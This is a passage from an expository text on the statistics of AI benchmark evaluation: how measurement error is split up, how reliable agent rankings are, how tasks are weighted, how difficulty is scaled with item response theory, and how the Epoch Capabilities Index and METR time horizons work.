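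Separating the two variances can also help an evaluator decide where to spend effort. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one on judging whether arguments are logically valid. NIST found that results on the same question were more consistent for the table task, but varied more between questions. For a single system that averages 83%, the within-item and between-item variances must add up to 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.141, so a task with less of one has more of the other. Repeating questions would therefore improve a generalised estimate more for the logic task than for the table task.

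### Why more tasks may not settle a ranking of agents

An evaluator samples more than questions. An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. It counts one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

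Their mixed model has a random effect for each benchmark, task, model and scaffold, and for most of the combinations. A model-scaffold effect, for example, is how much better or worse a model does with a given scaffold than we would expect from their separate averages. The table gives the estimates most relevant here, in log-odds. If the probability of success is p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which in the Rasch model equals ability minus difficulty.

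| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.45 | 6.00 |
| Task within a benchmark | 2.41 | 5.81 |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Model (M) | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Model and benchmark (MB) | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Model and scaffold (MS) | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Model, benchmark and scaffold (MBS) | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Model and task (MT) | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Benchmarks and tasks account for most of the variation, but a hard task lowers every model's score and leaves the ranking alone, provided that all the models attempt it. Rankings change when a model does unusually well or badly under particular conditions. Hardy and colleagues measure a ranking's reliability as the share of the variance between models' measured results that comes from lasting differences between the models. With b benchmarks, s scaffolds and t tasks in total, spread evenly, it is

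M / (M + MB/b + MS/s + MBS/(bs) + MT/t + R/(ts))

Here R is the remaining noise in a single attempt, which the logistic curve fixes at 3.29. Adding tasks shrinks only the last two terms. Putting the estimates from the table into the formula gives these approximate reliabilities:

| Benchmarks | Scaffolds | Tasks in total | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited | 0.46 |
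| 9 | 1 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 5 | 100 | 0.89 |

Spreading 100 tasks over nine benchmarks helps a great deal, whereas increasing the number of tasks from 100 to infinity barely does. Hardy and colleagues' own projection, which also accounts for uncertainty in the estimates, rises from about 0.44 for one benchmark to 0.75 for nine. Using five scaffolds means running every task five times.

They also fitted a separate model to each benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks run with two scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking of models was 0.148, and unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.153. The largest such gain on any benchmark was about 0.10. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, had reliability between 0.935 and 0.994 on all nine benchmarks. A company that will deploy a particular model with a particular scaffold can use that ranking, but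 a researcher who wants to know which model is better in general often can't.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which three language models rated language learners' writing. The reliability of the ratings was 0.93 when the three models were taken to represent language models in general. It was 0.98 when only those three models were of interest, so the higher figure is valid only for claims about them.

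The estimates for agents are rough. Each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on a single benchmark, so the 95% interval for the scaffold standard deviation runs from 0.06 to 1.74. Reliability also depends on which models are compared, since models of similar ability are hard to rank on any benchmark. As a check, Hardy and colleagues compared their estimates of model ability with results on four other agent benchmarks. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for the leaderboard's plain averages, although none of the four differences was individually statistically significant.

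A reliable ranking also doesn't guarantee a reliable score. An estimate of whether a model can solve more than 60% of tasks of some kind depends on how hard the sampled tasks are, so the large task variance makes it less reliable. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliability near zero on several.

### Nobody drew the questions at random

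Benchmark questions are seldom a random sample, though the population formulas treat them as one. Zhou, Wen and colleagues used the most recent LeetCode problems and call the population reading of their results an idealisation. Harbor-Index, a second set of agent tasks that Hardy and colleagues used, contains 82 tasks filtered from more than 6,000 candidates, partly by difficulty. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) takes a fixed bank of questions as its target because curators often include adversarial and unusual cases.

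The resulting error can be much larger than the standard error. Suppose 80% of the items in the real population are like the easier half of the 200-item benchmark. The system's generalised accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, but the benchmark's 95% interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.74. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) quotes the statistician Meng on this problem: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Here, a benchmark ten times as large with the same mix of items would give a narrower interval around the same wrong number.

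One response is to claim only that a score describes the benchmark. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) argues that the fixed benchmark is the right target when reporting results on a published test, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a bank of questions. A repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences between problems are not sampling noise. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, it scores 0.5 every time, but a method that treats the problems as random draws would give a standard error of 0.035 on 200 problems.

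Real results can come close to this extreme. Ye fitted a distribution of success rates to 1,022 problem-model pairs, then considered the share of problems that a model solves at least a given number of times in 128 runs. The variance of that share when the problems are fixed was typically about 6% of its variance when new problems are drawn each time.

Ye accepts that the wider population of tasks is the right target when a benchmark's problems stand in for it, and gives the example of asking whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Many users want to draw conclusions of this kind. A narrow fixed-benchmark interval is correct for that benchmark, but a reader who uses it to predict performance on new tasks will be overconfident. The population interval at least includes the variation expected from a new set of items produced in the same way, though those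 items may not represent the tasks the reader cares about.

The other response is to keep the general claim but state and test the assumption behind it. Keller and colleagues want evaluators to say which accuracy they are estimating and to disclose the assumptions of their statistical model. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) asks evaluators to declare in advance whether a list of problems is the whole target or a sample from a named population. An evaluator who names a population can then test the system on new items from it and check whether the new score agrees with the original, allowing for the uncertainty in both.

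Evaluators can also make the assumption true by sampling at random from a large bank, such as a year of real user requests. If the evaluator draws n items from a bank of N, the between-item variance in the population formula is multiplied by 1 − n/N. The result equals the fixed-benchmark formula when n = N and approaches the population formula as N grows. If the 200 items were drawn from a bank of 1,000, the standard error would be 0.018 with five runs per item. An interval based on this standard error holds for the bank however its items are distributed, but it covers next year's requests only if they resemble this year's. Without such a bank, the evaluator must decide how much weight to give each kind of task.

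## How should tasks be weighted when no population is given?

An overall score depends on which tasks the evaluator includes and how much each one counts. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the usual average as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) × E[R(π, μ)], summed over every task μ in M

Here M is the set of tasks, p(μ) is the weight of task μ, and E[R(π, μ)] is the expected score of system π on that task. The weights add up to 1. M and p define what the score measures, so an evaluator who changes either one measures something different, even if the benchmark keeps its name.

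The choice can be easy for a specialised system. A program that sorts parcels, for example, should be tested on sorting parcels. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, contrasts this kind of evaluation with measuring abilities, which a system might use on tasks it was not designed for. A general-purpose language model has no specified job from which an evaluator could determine M and p.

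The formula also assumes that scores on different tasks are in comparable units. If one task is scored from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second will dominate the average. Hernández-Orallo points out that this is not necessarily wrong, for example if both scores are amounts in euros. Otherwise the evaluator has to rescale the scores, which is a form of weighting, since doubling all the scores on a task has the same effect as doubling its weight. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, suggests setting a pass mark for each task and counting passes, but then the result depends on where the evaluator sets the marks.

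Reporting only a system's worst score on any task would avoid weights. But that score would still depend on M, and a single impossible task would make it zero for every system.

### Eight similar tasks and two others

If one system does better than another on every task, it scores higher under any weights, so the weights can change a ranking only when each system does better on at least one task. For example, a test might have ten tasks, eight of which belong to one family (say, fixing a certain kind of bug), while the other two are each in a family of their own. System X solves only the eight similar tasks. System Y solves two of those eight and both of the others.

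| Weighting | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per task | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Each task weighted by 1/√(family size) | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Equal weight per family | 0.33 | 0.75 |

With equal weight per family, Y scores (2/8 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.75. In the middle row, each of the eight similar tasks has weight 1/√8 = 0.35, so the family's total weight is 2.83. The other two tasks each have weight 1, so X scores 2.83/4.83 = 0.59.

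*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses the square-root rule for a set of 170 tasks to reduce the influence of large families. The rule is a compromise between equal weight per task and equal weight per family. Equal weight per task makes sense if each task is a separate piece of work that someone needs done, but if a family's eight tasks are nearly copies of each other, it counts one skill eight times. Equal weight per family fixes that, but a family of eight then counts no more than a single task that somebody happened to add.

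A statistical argument supports something in between. If every family measured the same underlying success rate, and results within a family had a correlation of ρ, the most precise average would give a family of n tasks a total weight proportional to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The expression equals n when the results are independent and 1 when they are identical. It matches the square-root rule for a family of eight if ρ is 0.26, but for a family of 100 only if ρ is 0.09, so no single correlation justifies the rule for every family size. The argument also depends on a system being equally good at every family, which is plainly false of X.

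Weighting each task by 1 over the square root of its family size puts X just ahead, but raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.55 would put Y ahead. Kwa and colleagues report a steady growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and this trend was not sensitive to the weighting. The models they tested tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, so changing the weights had less effect.

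The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a family. With equal weight per family, splitting the eight bug-fixing tasks into two families of four, for example by programming language, raises X's score from 0.33 to 0.50 and lowers Y's from 0.75 to 0.63, although no task or result has changed. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, complain that AI researchers pick tasks case by case, without a theory of how tasks relate to each other. Unlike an aircraft engineer who changes the wind speed in a simulation, an AI evaluator who swaps one task for another usually doesn't know what has changed or by how much.

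### Weighting by use or by what is at stake

One way to make weights less arbitrary is to base them on real-world data. The table shows a hypothetical coding assistant that gets three kinds of request.

| Request | Share of requests | Success rate | Cost of a failure | Weight by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short edit | 90% | 98% | €1 | 1.7% |
| Bug fix | 9% | 80% | €20 | 3.4% |
| Database migration | 1% | 20% | €5,000 | 94.9% |

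If each kind of request counts in proportion to how often people make it, the assistant scores 95.6%. This weighting is appealing because the score is easy to interpret as the share of actual requests that the assistant handles successfully.

The main problem with weighting tasks by use is that use depends on what systems can already do. If developers learn that the assistant is bad at migrations and stop asking for them, its score rises to 96.4%, although it hasn't improved. A system's score can also fall when it gets better, because its users start to send it harder work. Weights from last year's requests may therefore be least accurate for the systems that differ most from last year's.

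Weighting by frequency also ignores how much each failure matters. The weights in the last column of the table are each task's share of requests multiplied by the cost of a failure, rescaled to add up to 100%. With these weights, the assistant scores only 23%. This score is a better guide for the company that pays for the failures, since almost all of its expected losses come from migrations. Weighting by harm matters even more in tests for dangerous capabilities. Very few users will ask for help with a biological weapon, so weighting by frequency would give that task almost no weight.

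But nobody knows these costs very precisely, and here one guess determines most of the result. If a failed migration costs €500 instead of €5,000, the score is 43%. Market prices can partly solve this problem. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark mentioned by Kwa and colleagues, contains about 1,400 freelance programming jobs for which clients paid more than $1 million in total, so an evaluator can weight each job by its fee. However, a fee reflects what a job was worth to one client and leaves out any harm a bad solution would do to others.

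### Weighting by simplicity

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted weights that would not depend on any culture or market. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is any computable process that sends the agent observations and rewards, with a total reward of at most 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same positive weight. The proposed score is

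Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all such environments μ

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

The argument for giving simpler environments more weight is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, even though a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Agents that reason this way do well in simple environments, so this weighting raises their scores. The score also favours breadth. Deep Blue, the chess computer, would get a very low score because chess is only one fairly complex environment among many.

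The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. Legg and Hutter give the example of a complex environment that is very easy because the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no algorithm can find K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) estimates it by generating random programs, running the agent in the environments they describe, and averaging the results. Short programs come up more often, so their environments get more weight in the average without anyone having to calculate K.

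A more serious objection is that the simplest environments dominate the score. Going from complete failure to complete success in a 30-bit environment raises the score only as much as a gain of about 0.001 in a 20-bit one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100.

The weights also depend on the computer that runs the programs, known as the reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language can be long in another. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when the same kind of weighting is used to predict a sequence, a different machine adds only a limited number of errors, however long the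 sequence is. But a weighted score has no long run over which the difference could fade, and a change of 10 bits in K multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024.

The choice of machine can determine the result. If a one-bit program describes chess on some machine, and the programs for all other environments start with the same 20 bits, chess has a weight of 1/2 and everything else together has a weight of less than one in a million. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states more generally that a suitable machine can make any single environment determine an agent's score to within an arbitrarily small margin. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

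Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can change with the reference machine, and suggested allowing only simple machines. They expected the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. That may be true, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out, judging whether a machine is simple requires another reference machine, so the restriction doesn't remove the need to choose one.

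*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats Legg and Hutter's score as one of a large class of scores whose weights can be any non-negative numbers. An assessor could also derive the weights from an agreed definition of intelligence, but according to Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), no definition proposed so far is widely accepted.

### Giving every possible task the same weight

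Weighting all possible tasks equally gives every system the same average score, although it may seem fair when there is no reason to favour any task. Consider predictors that see the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and must guess the third. Each opening pair appears in two of the eight possible strings, once followed by 0 and once by 1, so a predictor that always gives the same answer to the same pair is right on exactly four of the eight. A rule that repeats the second digit and a rule that guesses its opposite both score 0.5.

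This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no method beats any other on average when the set contains all possible problems and shuffling them would not change their probabilities. The theorems apply only under those conditions, which real problems don't seem to meet. A world in which every regularity was as likely as its opposite would look like random noise. Hernández-Orallo says people often misread the theorems as proof that research on general methods is futile.

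A slight preference for regular strings is enough to break the tie. If 000 and 111 count twice as much as the other six, the rule that repeats the last digit scores 0.6 and its opposite scores 0.4. The evaluator therefore has to assume that some tasks are more likely or more important than others, because otherwise there is no difference between the rules to measure.

The theorems do not apply to equal weights on a short, hand-picked list of tasks. X and Y got different scores when each of the ten tasks counted equally, but those weights are only as neutral as the choice of tasks, and whoever made the list chose eight bug fixes.

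### Averaging over difficulty

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, proposes instead that the evaluator first decide how much each level of difficulty should count, and only then how to weight the tasks within a level. The idea comes from the C-test, in which people continue series of letters. In *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015), for example, the series a, d, g, j has a difficulty of 9 and continues with m, and the series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a difficulty of 12 and continues with g. Difficulty depends on the length and running time of programs that generate the series, and people's success rates fell as difficulty rose.

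In general, the score becomes

Ψ(π) = Σ w(h) × S(π, h), summed over difficulty levels h
S(π, h) = Σ p(μ | h) × E[R(π, μ)], summed over tasks μ of difficulty h

S(π, h) is the system's average score on tasks of difficulty h, w(h) is the weight of that difficulty level, and p(μ | h) is the weight of a task within it. A plot of S against h is called an agent response curve. Systems P and Q in the opening example would have different curves, even though their average scores were the same. If w(h) is 1 at every level, the total score is the area under the curve.

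That area could be infinite, because there is no hardest task. Hernández-Orallo avoids this by defining a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest program that performs it acceptably. If an agent is an 80-bit program, any task it succeeds on has a difficulty of at most 80, because the agent itself is an acceptable solution. Its curve must therefore drop to zero above that difficulty. This guarantee can fail if difficulty also includes the number of steps the program takes. The evaluator then needs a w(h) that shrinks for harder tasks or a limit on the range of difficulties.

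With this approach, the number of easy and hard tasks in a test no longer determines how much they count relative to each other. Adding a hundred easy tasks would only make the easy end of the curve more precise. The approach also avoids giving easy tasks most of the weight. Hernández-Orallo thinks hard tasks should count at least as much as easy ones, so that a system that can do everything up to difficulty 20 gets twice the score of one that stops at 10.

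Grouping tasks by difficulty still leaves open how to weight the tasks within each level. If all ten tasks in the earlier example are equally difficult, the response curve has a single point, and X's height there is still 0.80, 0.59 or 0.33, depending on the weights. Equal weights within a level don't work in general, because infinitely many tasks can share a difficulty. Hernández-Orallo suggests using 2^(−K) within each level, which makes the result depend on the reference machine again. The effect should be smaller, since trivial and impossible tasks fall at the extremes of difficulty and can no longer outweigh the rest.

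Giving every difficulty level equal weight still leaves a choice of scale, and two scales that put the tasks in the same order can rank systems differently. Suppose difficulty is the time that a task takes a human expert, starting from one minute. System E solves every task of up to an hour and nothing longer. System F solves 60% of tasks of up to four hours and nothing longer. If levels are equally spaced in minutes, E's area is 59 and F's is 0.6 × 239 = 143, so F is far ahead. If each level is twice as long as the one before, E's area is log₂ 60 = 5.9 and F's is 0.6 × log₂ 240 = 4.7, so E is ahead.

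Kwa and colleagues summarise a similar curve by one point instead of its area. They fit a curve like the Rasch model's, in which difficulty is the logarithm of the time the task takes a skilled person. Ability is the logarithm of the system's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it has an even chance of success. They estimate the horizon and the steepness of the curve from each system's results. This makes w(h) unnecessary, but the evaluator has to choose a success rate. E's horizon is one hour at both 50% and 80%, while F's is four hours at 50% and F has none at 80%. For the models Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% one, although both doubled about every seven months.

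How quickly AI seems to improve also depends on the length of the tasks used to measure it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple model in which a task of length n requires n independent steps to succeed. If the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, success on ten-step tasks rises from 90% to 95%, while the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the success rate is 50%) doubles from 69 steps to 138. The same improvement would therefore look modest on a benchmark of short tasks and large when measured by time horizon.

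### Testing more hard tasks without counting them more

A task's weight in the score need not match how often the evaluator tests it. Suppose 90% of the tasks that matter are easy for a system and it solves 99% of them, while the other 10% are hard and it solves 50% of them. Its true score is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941. If an evaluator who can run 200 tasks draws 180 easy ones and 20 hard ones, most of the 180 easy tests will add little information, because their results are nearly all the same.

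To make the estimate as precise as possible, the evaluator should test each group in proportion to its weight times the standard deviation of its results. This gives about 128 easy tasks and 72 hard ones, and cuts the standard error from 0.013 to 0.010. The plain average of the 200 results would now be about 0.81, which is far too low. To correct it, the evaluator weights each result by how much the task should count, divided by how likely it was to be drawn:

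estimate = (1/n) × Σ [p(μᵢ) / q(μᵢ)] × Rᵢ, summed over the n tests

Here p(μᵢ) is the task's weight in the target score, q(μᵢ) is its probability of selection on each draw, and Rᵢ is the result. In the example, an easy result is multiplied by 0.9/0.64 = 1.41 and a hard one by 0.1/0.36 = 0.28, which brings the expected estimate back to 0.941. The correction works because a task contributes p/q times its score with probability q, so the q's cancel and leave p times its score.

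Hernández-Orallo illustrates the same correction with five clusters of 60, 20, 70, 110 and 30 similar exercises. The evaluator tests ten exercises from each cluster, for variety, and multiplies each cluster's results by its size. The largest cluster then accounts for a fifth of the tests but 38% of the total weight.

The formula fails if q is zero for a task that should count. Kwa and colleagues note that the creators of some benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, kept only questions that the best models of the time got wrong. Reweighting can't recover performance on the discarded questions, because there are no results to reweight. The same problem arises if an evaluator tests only tasks of middling difficulty, unless they can estimate the results for the other tasks from a model of how success falls with difficulty.

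Very unequal ratios are also a problem, because a few results can dominate the score. If the evaluator of the coding assistant draws 200 requests at random from the log, about two will be database migrations. When failures are weighted by their cost, those two results carry about 95% of the weight. The sample should therefore contain a much larger share of migrations than the log does.

The same applies to testing an assessor, because its Brier score is also a weighted average over tasks. But an assessor has one advantage over a fixed benchmark score. It forecasts each instance separately, so a company with an unusual mix of work can average the forecasts using its own weights. That average will be reliable only if the assessor's training data included enough of the tasks the company weights most heavily.

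## What makes a task difficult, and for whom?

An evaluator who wants to plot success against difficulty needs a difficulty value for every task. It could come from the results of AI systems, from people's success rates or working times, from the complexity of finding a solution, or from a written rubric. These measures can give different difficulties for the same task. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers on paper takes most people several minutes, and many will make a mistake, although the method is simple enough to teach to a child. On a rubric, the task would probably score low for the knowledge it requires. A language model will almost never get it wrong if it can run code, but may often get it wrong if it has to answer immediately.

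| Source of difficulty | What it depends on | Effect of adding a system | Effect of adding an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of AI systems (item response theory) | Which systems the evaluator tests, and how it runs them | Can change the difficulty of every item | Can change other items' difficulties, because it changes the ability estimates |
| Human success rate or working time | Which people take part, and under what conditions | None | None on other items |
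| Complexity of finding a solution | The reference machine, and what counts as an acceptable solution | None | None on other items |
| Rubric level | The wording of the rubric, and the rater's judgement | None | None on other items |

The last three look more stable than the first. But using them to predict an AI system's success requires learning from AI results how success falls as difficulty rises, and that relationship can change with every new system or item.

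The third definition depends least on who takes the test. Hernández-Orallo's version uses the length of the shortest program that performs the task acceptably. A blind search through programs, shortest first, tries about 2^L of them before it reaches one of L bits. If each runs for t steps, the total work is about 2^L × t. The difficulty is the base-2 logarithm of that, L + log₂ t, so a 20-bit solution that takes 1,024 steps has a difficulty of 30. The difficulty stays the same after someone publishes the solution, although a language model that has read it may then solve the task easily. Since no algorithm can find the shortest program in general, the definition has been most useful for artificial tasks such as letter series.

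### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The simplest measure of difficulty based on AI results is the share of systems that fail an item, but this depends heavily on which systems are in the sample. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 on the Rasch scale, and two systems with abilities of −1 and 0 attempt it. Their expected failure rates are 73% and 50%, an average of 62%. Adding a system with an ability of 3, which has an expected failure rate of 5%, lowers the average to 43%, although the item hasn't changed.

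Item response theory tries to separate the difficulty of items from the ability of systems by estimating both at once. One common method starts by setting every item's difficulty to zero. For each system, it finds the ability at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. It then holds those abilities fixed and finds, for each item, the difficulty at which the expected number of systems that solve it equals the actual number. It repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. If every system fails an item, the estimate of its difficulty never settles, because a higher value always improves the fit.

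The systems don't all need to attempt the same items. Suppose there are two tests, one hard and one easy, and all the items within each test are equally difficult. System S takes both tests, T takes only the hard one, and U takes only the easy one.

| System | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| S | 90% | 50% |
| T | – | 73% |
| U | 50% | – |

S's scores have log-odds of 2.2 on the easy test and 0 on the hard test, so the hard test is 2.2 units harder. T's score on the hard test has log-odds of 1.0, which puts T 1.0 above S. U is 2.2 below S. T is therefore 3.2 above U, although they have no test in common. The model predicts that T would score 96% on the easy test.

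This comparison of T and U depends entirely on S. If S scored well on the easy test partly because its developer had trained it on similar questions, and it would otherwise have scored 80%, the gap between the tests would shrink from 2.2 to 1.4, and T's lead over U from 3.2 to 2.4. One unusual result would matter less if more systems had taken both tests. The choice of systems also affects the measured gaps between items, because systems have different strengths. If the Rasch model were exactly true, any sample of systems would give the same gaps, apart from chance. But if half the systems solve 80% of coding items and 50% of image items, and the other half do the reverse, the two kinds of item look equally hard overall. Image items would look 1.4 units harder than coding items if only the first half were tested, and 1.4 units easier if only the second half were.

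The data also can't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. In models that also give each item a slope, which sets how fast success rises with ability, the evaluator can multiply all the abilities and difficulties by 10 and divide the slopes by 10 without affecting the fit. The evaluator has to choose two fixed points, as the Celsius scale does with the freezing and boiling points of water. A system with an ability of 2 is not twice as able as one with an ability of 1, because a shift could turn those numbers into 102 and 101.

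Ratios of gaps stay the same when the scale changes, so we can say that one gap is twice another. But these ratios depend on the assumed shape of the curve. With a slope of 1, the logistic curve treats an improvement from 50% to 73% as equal to one from 73% to 88%. A curve of another shape might fit the same results about as well but give different gaps.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, uses this approach to put AI models on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the first version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the current index. It treats each benchmark as a single item, with

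expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the current index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. If new results showed that GPT-5 was better than previously thought, its score would stay at 150 and other models' scores would change. Epoch AI warns that a model's score may shift slightly even when nobody has tested it again, because the software fits all the data together.

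Which of two benchmarks is harder can depend on the model, even when both have the same difficulty rating. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ability of 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore harder for the weaker model, and WeirdML is harder for the stronger one. The Rasch model doesn't allow this reversal because it gives every item the same slope.

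The difficulty of very hard benchmarks is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues think their model probably overestimates it for the newest benchmarks, on which few AI models yet score well. Near zero, the curve is so flat that small changes in score correspond to large changes in difficulty. With a slope of 0.21, a rise from 1% to 2% corresponds to about 3.3 points on the current index, compared with 0.2 points for a rise from 50% to 51%. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

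A single scale also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. The difficulty of a coding benchmark therefore depends partly on which developers' models are in the data.

### Human time and METR's horizons

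The units of such an index have no meaning outside it. METR, a non-profit research organisation, instead measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. That time doesn't change when a new AI system appears, and most readers have a rough idea of what someone can do in two hours.

Nguyen and Fithian define the resulting measure of ability formally. For tasks drawn from some population, let p(t) be an AI's average chance of success on those that take a person time t. The AI's 50% time horizon, introduced by Kwa and colleagues, is the t at which p(t) = 0.5, and horizons for other success rates are defined the same way. The definition requires p(t) to fall steadily as t rises.

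The horizon is measured by how long people take to do a task, not how long an AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task must also be one coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

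METR's own statistical model fits a separate curve to each AI:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The AI's 50% horizon is 2^(α/β), where β is how much its log-odds of success fall for each doubling of the time humans need. In METR's data, β averages about 0.6. An AI with that β and a two-hour horizon has a 65% chance of succeeding at one-hour tasks, 35% at four-hour tasks and 23% at eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

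The time a task takes a human leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular AI. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of success on a task of that length was therefore often close to 0 or 1, but an assessor given only the human time would forecast about 0.5 for all of them.

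With this curve, a model's estimated horizon can also fall when its record improves. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The original curve had to slope gently to allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks, which kept its predicted success rate high on long tasks. Without those failures, a steeper curve fitted better.

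### Replacing the straight line with a curve

METR's model assumes that a task's difficulty increases linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026, using 26 AIs and 228 software tasks from 79 families. For each task, METR had typically timed about four attempts by professionals and taken the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it lacked a valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

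They compared three models, all with one slope β shared by every AI:

Baseline: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t
Shared spline: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)
Explanatory model: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ, where θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The baseline came from METR, which had found that one shared slope predicted results on unseen task families better than a separate slope for each AI. Estimating 26 slopes from so few tasks seems to add more noise than it removes. The drawback of a shared slope is that adding a new AI can slightly change the horizons of all the others.

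In the second model, f is a spline, a smooth curve made from several joined pieces. It converts human time into difficulty in the same way for every AI. The curve can bend but never decreases, so a longer task is never easier on average. METR had tried splines before without beating the baseline, probably because it fitted a separate one to each AI.

The third is an item response model. Each task has its own difficulty θ, which human time only partly predicts. The family effect makes related tasks harder or easier together, and the task effect covers whatever else is unusual about a task. The software alternates between estimating the tasks' difficulties from the AIs' results and refitting the curve through them. Nguyen and Fithian call this model "explanatory" because human time and family help account for the difficulties.

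The third model also gives less weight to repeated runs, because an AI's runs on the same task tend to have the same result. If runs were independent given the baseline's forecasts, an AI would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of the tasks it attempted, but the actual figure was 83%. To forecast success on a new task from its human time alone, the model averages over the difficulties that a task of that length might have.

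To cross-validate the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them, and scored its forecasts on the fifth, repeating this until every group had served as the test. Keeping families whole matters because fitting a model to one task in a family makes the others easier to forecast. They used four scores (the logarithmic score, the Brier score, and threshold scores around 50% and 80%), each with three ways of weighting the families, for a total of 12 measures.

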